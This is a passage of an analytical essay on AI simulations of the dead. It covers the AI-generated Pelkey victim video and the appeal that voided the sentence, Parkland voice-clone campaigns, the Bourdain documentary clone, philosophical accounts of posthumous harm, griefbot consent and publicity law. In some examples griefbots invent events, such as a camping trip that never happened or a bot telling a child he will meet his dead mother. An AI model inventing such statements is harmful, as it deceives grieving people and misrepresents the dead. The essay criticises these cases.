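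Novels and films also have a fixed text. Everyone who watches *Hotel Rwanda* sees the same scenes, so a survivor can object to one of them and other viewers can check whether the objection is fair. Ulloa and colleagues contrast this with language models, which generate new wording for each answer and can adapt it to the user. A conversational persona might give one pupil a false answer that no historian ever sees. The Wolff avatar is more like a film than a chatbot in this respect, at least in its introduction, which Ginsburg could quote and readers could debate.

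A fixed text can't be essential, though, because costumed guides work without one. A guide who plays a munitions worker improvises all day, and nobody records what she tells visitors. If a child asks whether she was frightened, she will probably make something up, but she knows which parts of her answer come from letters and which she invented. If a visitor asks how she knows, she can step out of the role and say that nobody knows. If she tells visitors something false, the museum can correct her, and she will probably remember the correction.

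Like an actress, a language model can step out of its role if its designers allow it. But its explanation of where an answer came from is also generated text, and may be as unreliable as the answer. Someone therefore has to keep the sources and transcripts and answer for mistakes. If the SPD published a script for Wolff with a named author and a source for each line, most of the objections that apply to Wolff but not to documentary drama would no longer apply. The objection to using the first person would remain, and it would also apply to an actress.

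### The case for letting them speak

About 196,000 Holocaust survivors were alive at the start of 2026, around 450 of them in Austria, according to Ö1's *Der Holocaust als Hologramm* (2026). Soon none will be alive. Pupils who would not read a volume of parliamentary speeches may watch a two-minute video, and Wolff is not widely known. Makhortykh, who has documented many of the failures described above, still thinks more responsive avatars of survivors could help pass on their history if institutions develop them responsibly.

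This is a good argument for putting Wolff on a screen, but that doesn't require inventing her sentences. Stenographers take down what members say in the Bundestag, so an actress or even a voice clone could speak lines Wolff is known to have delivered. The result would be less conversational, and some of her speeches may be dull, but pupils who quoted them would be quoting her own words.

The argument is stronger for people who left no testimony. Recorded testimony comes from survivors, and most of the people whom the Nazis deported to the death camps did not survive. Makhortykh and colleagues mention the hope that generated voices could speak for the murdered and so correct an injustice in the record. But the people with the best claim to such a voice are usually those about whom the least material exists. If a child left only a name on a transport list and one photograph, a model would have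 to invent nearly everything. Listeners would hear a typical child of the period and learn nothing more about the real one.

Öhman's *Wherever there is AI there is memory* (2025) offers a more philosophical defence of the idea that the dead can speak through software. He argues that data are the material traces of past events, and that training refines them into a system that can act. He concludes that an AI system is a window through which the past acts in the present, rather than an alien machine that interferes with it. He compares a model to a pancake, which consists of eggs, milk and flour even though nobody can pick them out.

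Öhman does not claim that the results are accurate, or that they are historical documents in the usual sense. Even if he is right about models in general, his account gives little support to a persona of one individual. The past that he sees acting through a language model comes from everyone whose writing went into it, and Wolff's share is tiny. He compares AI to gods that grew out of ancestor worship, as the identities of individual ancestors merged into a collective figure. A persona would have to separate one ancestor from that collective figure, and a prompt with Wolff's name and biography can do that only roughly.

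Öhman also fears that AI gives the past too much power over the present, for instance when courts rely on systems trained on old rulings. The complaint about Wolff is the reverse, that she seems to have been given present-day vocabulary, so living people are using her authority to say what they already think.

In his account of data, a note saying that an event happened yesterday is a trace of the act of writing, and the event may never have occurred. By that reasoning, the avatar's words are a trace of 2026. Anna Menny, a historian who spoke at the same conference as Bothe, said that those who preserve today's data also shape future histories. Historians will want to study the Wolff avatar as evidence of how a German party wished to remember her, but an archive that filed its lines among her speeches would mislead them.

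## Dead victims speaking in court and in political campaigns

Mistaking an invented line for testimony is more serious in court than in a history book. A judge may already have sent somebody to prison by the time the mistake is found, while a historian can correct it in the next edition.

In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas honked at a car that had cut in front of him at a red light in Arizona. According to the legal commentary site Balls & Strikes, the driver, Christopher Pelkey, got out, walked towards him and threw up his hands, and Horcasitas shot him in the chest. Horcasitas claimed self-defence. A first jury found him guilty, but a court threw out the verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter in 2025.

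### The video at the sentencing

Judge Todd Lang held the sentencing hearing on 1 May 2025. He had nearly 50 letters about Pelkey, according to CBS News, and ten people spoke in Pelkey's support. Then the family played a video in which Pelkey seemed to address the court.

His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script. She told NPR that she had struggled to write her own statement but kept hearing in her head what her brother would say (Michigan Public, 2025). Her husband made the video, which mixed real footage of Pelkey with a synthetic face and voice. The simulated Pelkey thanked those who had come, told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and said he believed in forgiveness.

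In the video's opening notice, quoted in WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*, the figure introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI" that used his picture and voice profile. The notice covered the face and voice but not who wrote the words. Lang still seems to have understood that the words were the family's, since he told them, "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart, as you saw it."

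Even so, the judge responded to the video as though Pelkey had spoken. He said, "I loved that AI," and called the message "genuine". He spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" and remarked, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." If Pelkey had written a statement that didn't ask for the maximum, the omission might have been evidence of what he wanted. But his sister wrote the script, and the family had asked for the maximum in their own statements.

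After the plea for forgiveness, Lang imposed a sentence of ten and a half years. This was the longest term available, because the State had alleged no aggravating factors. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, according to the appeal ruling as reported in Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). Early press reports said the sentence exceeded the prosecution's request by one year, not one and a half.

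### Why a sentencing hearing let it in

A trial decides whether the defendant did what the prosecution alleges, and strict rules limit what the jury may hear. By sentencing, that question is settled, and the judge chooses a punishment. The judge may consider a much wider range of material, including letters from people who never testify. Victims and their relatives can describe what the crime did to them.

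Arizona gives people who make victim impact statements unusual freedom. They do not speak as witnesses, need not show the statement to the defence beforehand and do not face cross-examination, although both sides may respond. The state accepts impact statements in any digital format, according to an Associated Press report carried by News-Press NOW, so the family could play the video without breaking an obvious rule. Lang first saw it in the courtroom. Defence counsel had no advance notice and did not object.

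In May 2025 several experts saw limited danger in using an AI video of a dead victim at sentencing. Maura Grossman, who studies AI in the courts, noted in OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025) that the audience was a judge, not a jury. One legal expert told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the analysis "would be very different" before a jury. A *Reason* magazine essay, reposted as Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer’s Victim Be Able to “Speak” at a Sentencing*, called the technique a useful innovation that courts should generally allow, within reasonable limits.

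The argument about judges assumes that legal training protects them from this sort of influence. Lang's remarks are evidence against that assumption, though they are only one example.

### The appeal

Horcasitas appealed the same day. His lawyer at sentencing, Jason Lamm, accepted that victims have an "unfettered right" to give their views, but questioned how much the judge had relied on the video. The family filed its own brief as crime victims, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals' docket for *State v. Horcasitas* (2026).

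According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the State and the family argued that the video plainly credited Wales and was no different from other videos shown at sentencing. The State also argued that the script was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother, Pelkey, and believed he would have said these things, and because the script agreed with a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother had read in court.

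That last point arguably helps the other side, because the court already had something in Pelkey's own words. If the script agreed with those words, it added little that the judge could properly use, and anything beyond them came from Wales.

On 30 September 2026 three judges upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Horcasitas hadn't objected at the hearing, so he had to show "fundamental error", a mistake serious enough to deprive him of a fair proceeding. The judges found that he had. They compared the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, which the Arizona Supreme Court had considered in *State v. Rose* (2013). Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports that those photographs had come close to unfair prejudice. But the children really had stood at the grave, while the video "does not reflect actual events".

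The judges accepted the real footage of Pelkey and ruled out only the synthetic statements, as Brown (2026) notes in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*. They therefore distinguished between selecting a man's recorded words and generating new ones, even within a single video.

The judges objected mainly that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim himself thought. They pointed to a line in which the simulated Pelkey called the video "a true representation" of who he was. The video had opened with a notice that software had made the figure, but the judges wrote that "no disclaimer could cure that error."

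The ruling is weakest on how the video affected the sentence. The appeal judges admitted that the record did not show precisely how it had influenced Lang, though they had "no question it played a role". It may have made Pelkey more lovable and so made his death seem worse, but Lang might have given the same sentence without it. Wales told Gault that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, although he refers to it several times in the passage the appeal judges quoted. The judges didn't need to settle its effect on the sentence to find the hearing unfair, so the case doesn't prove that the video added a year and a half.

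The opinion is published, so it guides trial courts in Arizona, but courts elsewhere do not have to follow it. Lang is due to conduct the new sentencing, which had no date as of early October.

### What would happen at a trial

Suppose prosecutors had shown the jury a similar video in which Pelkey said, "I only walked over to ask if he was all right." That line would bear directly on the self-defence claim, because the jury had to consider whether Horcasitas had reason to fear the man approaching him. But Wales didn't know why Pelkey got out of his car, unless he had somehow told her.

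Evidence law normally requires witnesses to have personal knowledge of what they describe. It also restricts hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered in court to prove that it is true. A neighbour who testifies "Pelkey told me he was angry that morning" is passing on hearsay if the aim is to prove that Pelkey was angry. The jury can watch only the neighbour answer questions, not Pelkey. The rules have many exceptions, including one for statements about the speaker's own state of mind at the time, so the neighbour's evidence might still be admitted.

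In criminal cases, the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution also gives defendants a right to confront opposing witnesses. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally can't use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement, roughly one made with a prosecution in view, unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. The Supreme Court held in *Giles v. California* (2008) that a defendant who killed the witness loses this right only if he did so to stop the witness testifying, which nobody suggests Horcasitas did.

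| What the jury hears | Who composed it | Whom the defence can question |
|---|---|---|
| A text message from Pelkey's phone | Pelkey | Nobody, so it needs a hearsay exception or another use |
| "My brother was a forgiving man" | Wales | Wales, who knew him |
| The invented line about walking over, scripted by Wales | Wales | Wales, who wasn't there |
| The same line, composed by a language model | Nobody | At most an engineer, who can explain the software |

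The line in the third row fails as testimony even without the hearsay rule, because it is Wales's own statement about an event she didn't see. Playing it in her brother's voice doesn't give her knowledge of that event. For lines about his beliefs, such as his faith in forgiveness, she could describe what he said and did over 37 years, and the defence could ask her about the times he was less forgiving.

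The fourth row is stranger because American courts usually define hearsay as a statement by a person, so text that a machine composed may not count as hearsay at all. In that case, the rule designed for absent speakers wouldn't apply, and judges would need another ground for excluding the text.

### Rule 707 and other responses

The federal courts have been considering a rule on machine-generated evidence, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. It would apply when a party offers machine-generated output without an expert witness and an expert giving the same information would have to satisfy Rule 702. The output would have to meet the Rule 702 standard, which requires that it help the court, rest on sufficient facts and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took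 comments until February 2026. If the rule passes every later stage, it would take effect in December 2027 at the earliest under the usual timetable.

A griefbot's account of what a dead man was thinking should fail this test, because nobody can show that such predictions are reliable. But the draft rule would not have affected the Pelkey video. Federal evidence rules don't govern Arizona courts, and they mostly don't apply at federal sentencings either. A person also wrote the video's words, so the problem was that they appeared to be Pelkey's, which a test of the software's reliability doesn't address.

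Rules against deepfakes also don't cover the Pelkey video, because the family hid nothing about its origin. The federal rule-makers have drafted, but held in reserve, a procedure for challenging evidence that may be a forgery. That procedure would suit a case like *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, in which a California judge ended a housing lawsuit in September 2025 because the plaintiffs had submitted what she found to be a fake video of a witness.

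Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, told CNN in a report carried by KVIA that opposing lawyers should see AI-generated material and be able to object before anyone plays it in court. This suggestion is more useful because advance notice would have given Lamm time to object and Lang time to think before he reacted, though it would not have brought the script any closer to Pelkey's own words. Arizona's courts also have a committee studying AI.

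### The dead in campaigns

Political campaigns have no judge to exclude anything, and some have gone further than the Pelkey family did.

After their son Joaquin was killed in the Parkland school shooting, Manuel and Patricia Oliver founded a group called Change the Ref to campaign on gun violence. In 2020 it released a video in which a simulated Joaquin asked people to vote on his behalf because he no longer could. In February 2024 the group launched the Shotline with March for Our Lives, another group formed after the shooting. Its website let visitors send members of Congress a phone call in the cloned voice of one of six people killed by guns. The campaign and the families prepared the messages, and the families authorised the voices. In Joaquin's call, the cloned voice said that his parents had used AI to recreate it.

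One of the voices belonged to Uziyah Garcia, a ten-year-old killed at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The message included the number of classmates and teachers who died with him, which he could not have known because it comes from later reports. The call took the form of an eyewitness account, although no congressional aide would have mistaken it for a message from a living child.

The interview with Jim Acosta in August 2025, on what would have been Joaquin's 25th birthday, differed because a language model, rather than a person, composed the answers. His parents supplied the material and authorised the simulation, and Acosta chose the questions. Asked about a solution to gun violence, the simulation recommended stronger gun laws, mental health support and community engagement. The answer sounds like a policy leaflet and gives a listener no idea how this particular teenager talked or argued,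 though his parents may well be right that he would have agreed with it.

Acosta said afterwards that he really felt he had been speaking with Joaquin. He knew that it was an AI, as Lang had in Arizona. Both men were also speaking to a bereaved family, so some of what they said may have been kindness, and their remarks should not be taken as a measure of what they believed.

In another case, a November 2023 broadcast for Tamils abroad showed a middle-aged woman introduced as Duwaraka, the daughter of Velupillai Prabhakaran. He founded the Tamil Tigers, the separatist army defeated in Sri Lanka's civil war. The woman urged Tamils around the world to continue the political struggle. Duwaraka had reportedly died in an air strike in 2009, aged 23. A fact-checker in India, Muralikrishnan Chinnadurai, noticed glitches in the picture and concluded that AI had generated her. Nobody has clearly taken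 responsibility for the speech, and it remains unclear who wrote or authorised it.

The Olivers and Wales told their audiences that the speaker was dead, but this video presented its speaker as alive. Some viewers had reason to hope she was, because searchers never found her body. The video gave instructions under a dead leader's family name, but their author was unknown and could not be questioned about them, whereas the avatar of Jeanette Wolff at least carried a party's name.

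### Who gets to say what the dead would have said

Families have a serious case for using AI this way. Wales had known her brother all his life, and the court had discussed him for years mostly as the man who got out of the car. She told KYMA that she wanted "to humanize Chris" (*Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case*, 2026). Courts already allow people to speak for those who can't, as guardians do for children and lawyers do for nearly everyone. Wales also told Gault that American courts took about 15 years and five landmark cases to accept photographs, and that her video might simply be early.

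The comparison with photographs is weaker than it looks. Courts learned to accept photographs as traces of something that had been in front of a camera, and the appeal judges accepted the footage of Pelkey for much the same reason. The comparison with representatives is better, but a guardian speaks openly as a guardian, so listeners know whom to question and can allow for her interests. Wales openly wanted to sway the judge, as an advocate should, but people don't expect that of a witness.

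Derek Leben, an ethicist who spoke to Reuters, raised a further doubt. In Salgado and Goudsward's *Family creates AI video to depict Arizona man addressing his killer* (2025), he questions whether later families will be as faithful to what the victim would have wanted. Suppose that Horcasitas's relatives had made a rival video in which Pelkey apologised for getting out of his car. They might even have guessed right. No court would have played it, and the reason would have had little to do with accuracy. Pelkey's family had standing to speak because of their relationship to him, and that standing is a reason to hear their opinion *as* theirs. (Whether it also lets them consent to the use of his face is a separate question.)

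In politics, simulated victims of the Parkland shooting could argue opposite sides. Andrew Pollack, whose daughter Meadow died in the same shooting as Joaquin, has campaigned for school security and argued against treating gun control as the answer. If he made a simulation of Meadow, it could debate gun laws with the simulation of Joaquin on television. Viewers would learn what the two fathers think, which the fathers can already tell them directly.

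### Reading the same words aloud

Wales expects to deliver the script again at the new sentencing and is ready to read it herself. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she told Gault. "The delivery method will." Her willingness to read it raises the question of what a judge would lose by hearing the script from her instead of from the AI version of Chris.

The judge would still hear every sentence Wales wrote, and if she couldn't bear to read them, someone else could. The ruling allows real footage, so he could also see Pelkey's face and hear his voice. He would learn what Wales believes about her brother, and could weigh it knowing that she loved him and wanted to affect the outcome. The only thing missing would be the video of Pelkey appearing to forgive the man who killed him, which Pelkey never did.

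Some of the video's force may come from its vividness rather than borrowed authority. A good actor can make an audience cry without persuading anyone that the events happened, and Wales compared her video to a film. But vividness that carries no information about the victim or the harm doesn't help a judge choose a prison term. Wales called the experience "healing", but the family could have had that benefit by watching the video at home.

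For a campaign the answer is less clear, because attention has value in itself. A congressional office can easily ignore another letter from a grieving father, and few journalists would have covered the Olivers' views on gun laws if Manuel had simply repeated them. Campaigners are entitled to use striking methods, and the Shotline call in Joaquin's voice came closest to doing so fairly, because listeners learned from the script who had recreated him and why. Naming whoever wrote the words would have made it fairer still. In the interview, no one had written Joaquin's words, so there was no author to name.

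Nobody seems to have tested this by presenting the same text to comparable groups, with a relative delivering it to one and an avatar to the other, and then asking what sentence or policy they favour. The new hearing in Arizona will put the same script before the same judge, but it won't be a clean comparison because Lang has already seen the video.

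## Whose consent is needed, and for what

Christopher Pelkey's family approved the video that the Arizona judge watched. Pelkey couldn't, and he had probably never considered the possibility. People who discuss such cases tend to wonder whether the dead person "would have agreed", as if there were one thing to agree to. There are at least four:

- keeping the person's words, such as letters, messages and recordings
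- replaying those words to other people
- imitating the person's voice
- generating new statements and presenting them as the person's own

Permission for one of these isn't permission for the others. The woman from the munitions factory might have been happy for her daughter to keep her letters but not to pass them around the family. Archives regularly deal with this, and many accept private papers on condition that they stay closed for some decades.

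People who are losing their speech to motor neurone disease often record themselves so that a synthesiser can later talk in something like their own voice. They have clearly agreed to the imitation, but while they are alive they also choose every word it says. A son who kept using the synthesiser after his father's death would be choosing the words himself, and would need a permission his father may never have thought of giving.

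Spitale and Germani make a similar point about writing. A person may be content for relatives to read her diary after her death and still object to software that uses it to produce new statements in her name. The software could be a text chatbot, so a family can generate these statements without imitating her voice.

Rebecca Nolan was 14 when her father died. Fifteen years later she used recordings he had made to build a griefbot with his cloned voice. Beauchemin reports that the bot described a camping trip from her childhood that Nolan says never happened. She kept telling it to stick to the recordings. By making those recordings, her father can't have consented to his voice describing a trip that the software invented.

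### Release forms from before generative AI

Much of the recorded testimony of Holocaust survivors dates from the 1990s. The Shoah Foundation alone filmed about 50,000 interviews between 1994 and 1999, and the interviewees signed releases. Suppose a survivor signed a release in 1996 that let an archive use the interview "in any medium now known or later invented". Such clauses are common in media contracts.

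The clause plainly covers putting the videotape on a website. It probably also covers cutting the tape into clips and letting software pick among them, though some survivors might have minded hearing a continuous account broken up. But the clause concerns ways of showing the interview, and a chatbot's generated reply isn't in the interview, though a lawyer for the archive could argue that a chatbot is just another medium. A release that also allowed "adaptations" would strengthen that argument, but it would be little evidence of what the survivor had in mind, because in 1996 an adaptation meant a documentary or a schoolbook.

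People sometimes give open-ended consent, for example when they leave their bodies to a medical school without knowing who will study them or how. Some survivors would surely have said that they wanted young people to hear their story by whatever means worked. That is a good reason to read old release forms generously when only the means of delivery is new, but it doesn't permit anyone to add to the story. An archive can still ask its living interviewees whether they consent.

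### Anthony Bourdain's voice in *Roadrunner*

The chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain died in 2018. In 2021 the director Morgan Neville released *Roadrunner*, a documentary about him that contains about 45 seconds of cloned speech. Neville wanted to use Bourdain's voice for a few lines that Bourdain had written but never said aloud, so he gave a software company about a dozen hours of recordings. One of the lines comes from an email in which Bourdain wonders whether his friend, the artist David Choe, is happy. The film doesn't mark the cloned lines, and Neville told *The New Yorker* that viewers weren't going to know which lines they were.

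Neville defended himself by saying that he hadn't put words into Bourdain's mouth, which seems right as far as the wording goes. But Bourdain wrote the email to one friend, so reading it to cinema audiences in any voice needed his permission, which he hadn't obviously given. He also never performed it. An actor's reading would have made this clear, whereas the clone sounds like a recording of Bourdain in despair, in a tone he didn't choose, in a film that leads up to his suicide.

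It is also unclear who agreed. Neville said he had checked with Bourdain's widow and literary executor, and that they thought Bourdain would have been fine with it. His widow, Ottavia Busia-Bourdain, wrote on Twitter that she was "NOT the one who said Tony would have been cool with that". She was better placed than Neville to predict what Bourdain would have accepted, but even if she had said he would have been fine with it, that prediction would not have been his consent.

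### Whether the dead can be wronged

All of this assumes that Bourdain can still be owed something. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because it is absent while we exist and we no longer exist once it comes. Someone who doesn't exist can't experience anything, so on his view nothing can be good or bad for her. A griefbot that gives the grandmother an invented lover would not harm her, even if she had left written orders against it. If someone left no orders, what she would have wanted would be irrelevant.

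Epicurus seems to have acted as though his wishes would still count after his death. He left a detailed will that provided for an annual celebration of his birthday, and Cicero teased him for it.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argues in *Harm to Others* (1984) that to harm someone is to set back something she has a stake in, even if she never experiences the effects. If strangers in a distant city ruin her reputation and she never hears of it, Feinberg thinks they have harmed her, because she had an interest in having a good name, not just in believing she had one. On this view, it makes little difference whether she never hears of it because she is far away or because she is dead.

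That leaves a puzzle about who the victim is, since by then there is only a corpse. George Pitcher's paper *The Misfortunes of the Dead*, from the same year, answers that the victim is the woman as she was while alive, whom he calls the ante-mortem person. The later event makes something true of her while she was alive, without causing anything in the past. In his example, if the world were destroyed during the next presidency, it would already be true that the current president is the next-to-last. Feinberg adopted this account. Lawyers have used the idea too. *Governing ghostbots*, by Harbinja, Edwards and McVey (2023), considers possible harm to "the deceased's antemortem persona".

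An Epicurean won't be satisfied, because being the second-to-last president doesn't make anyone's life go worse, and Pitcher's argument requires that the griefbot made the woman's life go worse decades before anyone built it. They disagree about whether a life can go badly in ways that the person living it never feels. Most people seem to think that a wife's life goes worse if her husband deceives her for forty years, even if she never finds out, and it isn't obvious why it should matter so much whether the deception happens during her life or after it.

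On Feinberg and Pitcher's account, when a dead person left no instructions, her family has to work out what she cared about. If she died in 1990, she can't have had a wish about griefbots. Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression?* (2025) makes this point about Joaquin Oliver, who couldn't have known in 2018 that anyone could simulate him. But she may have been a private person, or have hated it when others spoke for her, and a griefbot can set back those interests even if she had never heard of one. Or she may have been a show-off who would have loved it. If nobody knows, the theory doesn't settle whether a griefbot would set back her interests. The family can't find out by asking the griefbot, because its answer would be just another generated statement.

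Carl Öhman and the philosopher Luciano Floridi address cases where a dead person's wishes are unknown by comparing the person's data to a body. The museum profession's code of ethics requires respect for human remains whatever the dead person thought about museums. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) describes Öhman and Floridi's argument that digital remains are an "informational corpse" with a value of its own, so nobody may use them solely as a means to something else, such as profit. Öhman and Floridi would therefore forbid companies to recreate someone's relative or friend unless the dead person had consented. On this view, silence counts as refusal, whether the person was private or liked attention.

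Critics in medical ethics complain that "dignity" is too vague to settle anything. The comparison with a body also fits her letters, which she left behind, better than it fits the line about the powder room, which was made from what she left behind. Perhaps that makes the line worse, as carving a figure from her bones would be worse than storing them carelessly. But Victorian mourners wore brooches woven from dead relatives' hair, and few people think they were desecrating anyone. Whether the analogy counts against the line seems to depend on which custom one chooses for the comparison.

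Even an Epicurean can argue from the interests of the living. People want to know that others will respect their wishes after they die, just as they want their wills to stand. Relatives can also be hurt. Spitale and Germani report that when fans of the Chinese singer Qiao Renliang made an avatar of him, his parents said that it "exposed scars" and that nobody had asked them. The data also nearly always include other people. Other people had written most of the messages behind Wellyanto and colleagues' chatbot. A widow who uploads her husband's chats may also be uploading messages from his sister, who may not know.

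If only the interests of the living count, how well a dead woman is protected depends on her survivors' feelings if she left no instructions. A griefbot that her whole family wants would be fine even if she would have loathed it. Van Gogh, with nobody left to be upset on his behalf, would have almost no protection beyond the public's interest in an accurate record. *A Right to Be Left Dead*, an article in the *California Law Review*, takes a middle position by proposing a narrow individual right against unauthorised reanimation that gives way to critical interests of the living.

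Feinberg's account seems the most convincing of these, mainly because it explains why a person's clear refusal should still bind others after that person dies. It is least useful in the most common case, where the person said nothing about the matter.

### When the living don't want the bot

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska doubt that a ban on unauthorised griefbots would work, partly because a company can't easily check what a dead person agreed to. They suggest that services should prompt whoever supplies the data to think about the dead person's wishes, for instance by asking whether the two ever discussed how that person wanted to be remembered. This is much weaker than consent, because a user can answer no and continue.

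Their more original proposal is a principle of mutual consent, which requires agreement from both the person being simulated and the person who will talk to the bot. They separate three roles: the data donor, whose words go into the simulation; the data recipient, who holds those words after the donor dies; and the service interactant, who uses the result. One person can fill the last two roles, as the grandson does.

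They argue for it with invented scenarios. In one, Henry, a dying man of 67, secretly builds a bot of himself with a service called Stay and names his adult children as its users. A few days after the funeral, each of them gets an email with a link. His son Simon ignores it and gets a barrage of reminders, including emails written by the simulated Henry. His daughter Rebecca finds the conversations comforting at first, then exhausting. She feels guilty about stopping, but eventually asks the company to switch the bot off. The company refuses because Henry has prepaid for twenty years.

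Henry had consented to everything, but nobody had asked his children. Under mutual consent, the company would need their explicit agreement before introducing them to the bot, and they could withdraw at any time. Bots of anyone except historical public figures would also stay off social media and send no notifications outside their own platform. In the University of Cambridge's summary of the work, Hollanek suggests that families might mark a bot's retirement with something like a digital funeral.

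Asking is awkward, because even an email offering a simulation of one's father is an unwelcome surprise in the week of his funeral. Henry could have raised it while he was alive, and the principle would be stronger if it required him to. The principle also doesn't settle what happens if Rebecca wants to continue and Simon can't bear for the simulation to exist. Simon can decline to use it but can't veto his sister's use, and it is hard to say whether he should be able to.

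Another scenario shows how little a donor's consent can cover. Anna, who is dying, uploads her messages and recordings to an app called Paren't, talks to the bot regularly and adjusts its replies, all with her husband's agreement. Few real donors will do as much. After her death, the bot tells her eight-year-old son that they will soon meet in person. Anna never agreed to that statement and would presumably have been horrified by it. Her son can't meaningfully consent to using the bot, and Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would restrict such services to adults.

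In a third story, a simulated grandmother interrupts her granddaughter's cooking to recommend a delivery service for the carbonara. Here the advertiser supplies the new statement, so a donor would need to know whether anyone may write new statements for her and, if so, who. These stories were written to expose risks and are not evidence of how often such things happen.

### What people say they would accept

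The legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki tested how much a dead person's wishes matter to the public. American adults read about a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident and whose friends consider paying a company to recreate her digitally. Participants were then randomly assigned to learn either that she had agreed to be recreated or that she had refused. Both groups rated the plan's social acceptability on a five-point scale, and their average ratings differed by two points. Iwasaki also ran a survey, without random assignment, in which the woman's wishes stayed unknown.

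| What respondents knew | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| She had agreed | 58% |
| Her view was unknown, but her parents had agreed | 27% |
| Her view was unknown | 11.3% |
| She had refused | 3% |

Her refusal lowers acceptance only slightly because hardly anyone accepted the plan even when her wishes were unknown. Compared with not knowing her wishes, her parents' agreement raises acceptance about a third as much as her own consent does, though this is a rough comparison across two studies. The effect of her parents' agreement matters because most of the laws described below let relatives decide.

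Iwasaki also had people imagine being the woman. 28% would agree to being recreated, and 59% were against it. When asked to imagine being her parents, 17% would agree to having their child recreated.

If 100 people like these respondents died without leaving instructions, an opt-out default, which allows a simulation unless the person objected, would go against the wishes of 59. An opt-in default, which forbids a simulation without the person's consent, would go against the wishes of 28. De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* quotes Iwasaki's conclusion that opt-in "might be one way to protect their rights". According to Iwasaki, Harbinja and colleagues favour opt-out.

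The calculation gives both mistakes equal weight, though one may be worse than the other. People who wanted a simulation but didn't get one under an opt-in rule could have avoided this by leaving a note, as could people simulated against their wishes under an opt-out rule, but hardly anyone leaves one. The story may also have made respondents more likely to say no, because the woman in it dies young and suddenly, and her friends, not her family, want the simulation. A grandmother thinking of her grandchildren might answer differently. Because respondents judged "digital resurrection" as a whole, the results don't show whether they would object to recorded answers or to a cloned voice reading a real letter.

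The 2026 Canadian survey that Beauchemin reports asked whether people would use a griefbot, which is a different question from whether they would mind being simulated. A man might never want to talk to a simulation of his wife and still not mind if she talked to one of him.

### What the law says

The table covers American state law, a bill, a proposal, and the general data protection and civil codes of the EU and China.

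| Law | Who decides after the death | How long | Ordinary people | Private griefbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1836 | Whoever received the right by will or contract, otherwise spouse, children, grandchildren or parents | 70 years | Only if their name, voice or likeness had commercial value at death or because of it | Not of ordinary people |
| New York, § 50-f | Whoever received the right, otherwise heirs | 40 years | Same test, and the replica rule covers only performers | Not of ordinary people |
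| NO FAKES, a federal bill | Heirs, executors or others who receive the right | 10 years, longer with active public use, at most 70 | Yes | Heirs could authorise their own |
| Denmark, 2025 proposal | Presumably heirs | 50 years | Yes | No, unless someone makes them public |
| EU, GDPR | Nobody, unless a member state has its own rule | None | Excludes all the dead | No |
| China, Civil Code | Spouse, children and parents, then other close relatives | No fixed term | Yes | Only if an entitled relative objects |

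The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024) makes anyone who puts an unauthorised digital replica of a deceased personality into a film or sound recording liable for at least $10,000. Under its inheritance rules, a widow with two children owns half of the right to authorise replicas, and each child owns a quarter. Consent requires more than half, so the widow and at least one child must agree.

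The act lets documentaries use replicas without consent, unless the makers intend to create, and do create, the false impression that the replica is an authentic recording. *Roadrunner* came out before the act and might not have qualified for this exception, because its director, Neville, didn't expect viewers to be able to tell which lines were cloned. Authorised reuse of existing recordings doesn't count as a replica, so the act should not apply to archives of recorded answers.

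New York's law, which Counsel Stack's *§ 50-f. Right of publicity* reproduces, protects people who lived in the state when they died. Advertisers and merchandisers need consent to use anyone whose likeness had commercial value. But the rule on digital replicas protects only people who acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living, so a survivor who spent decades lecturing in schools would not be covered. According to *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*, the statute applies only to deaths on or after 29 May 2021.

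Until recently, a film-maker in New York could avoid liability by stating in the credits that nobody had authorised the replica. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) removed that option and widened the definition of a replica. The law firm MSK dates the change to 11 December 2025. Both states exempt political campaigns, so neither statute would stop a candidate from using a dead teenager's cloned voice over his parents' objections.

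The NO FAKES bill would go further than either state. Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's text, the right continues after death whether or not the person ever made money from it, so it would cover the woman from the munitions factory. The version before the U.S. Congress gives her heirs ten years of exclusive control, which they can extend by showing active, authorised public use. IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) puts the outer limit at 70 years. A family that uses its griefbot only in private would probably lose control after ten years.

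Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) notes that licences under the bill would have to be in writing and describe the intended uses specifically. The bill comes closer than any of the other texts to separating the four permissions. Donaldson (2026) reports that the committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. It went onto the Senate's calendar six days later but has not become law.

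In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law so that everyone could object to realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or body. The proposal covers only publicly shared imitations, so it wouldn't apply to a griefbot that a widow uses privately on her phone.

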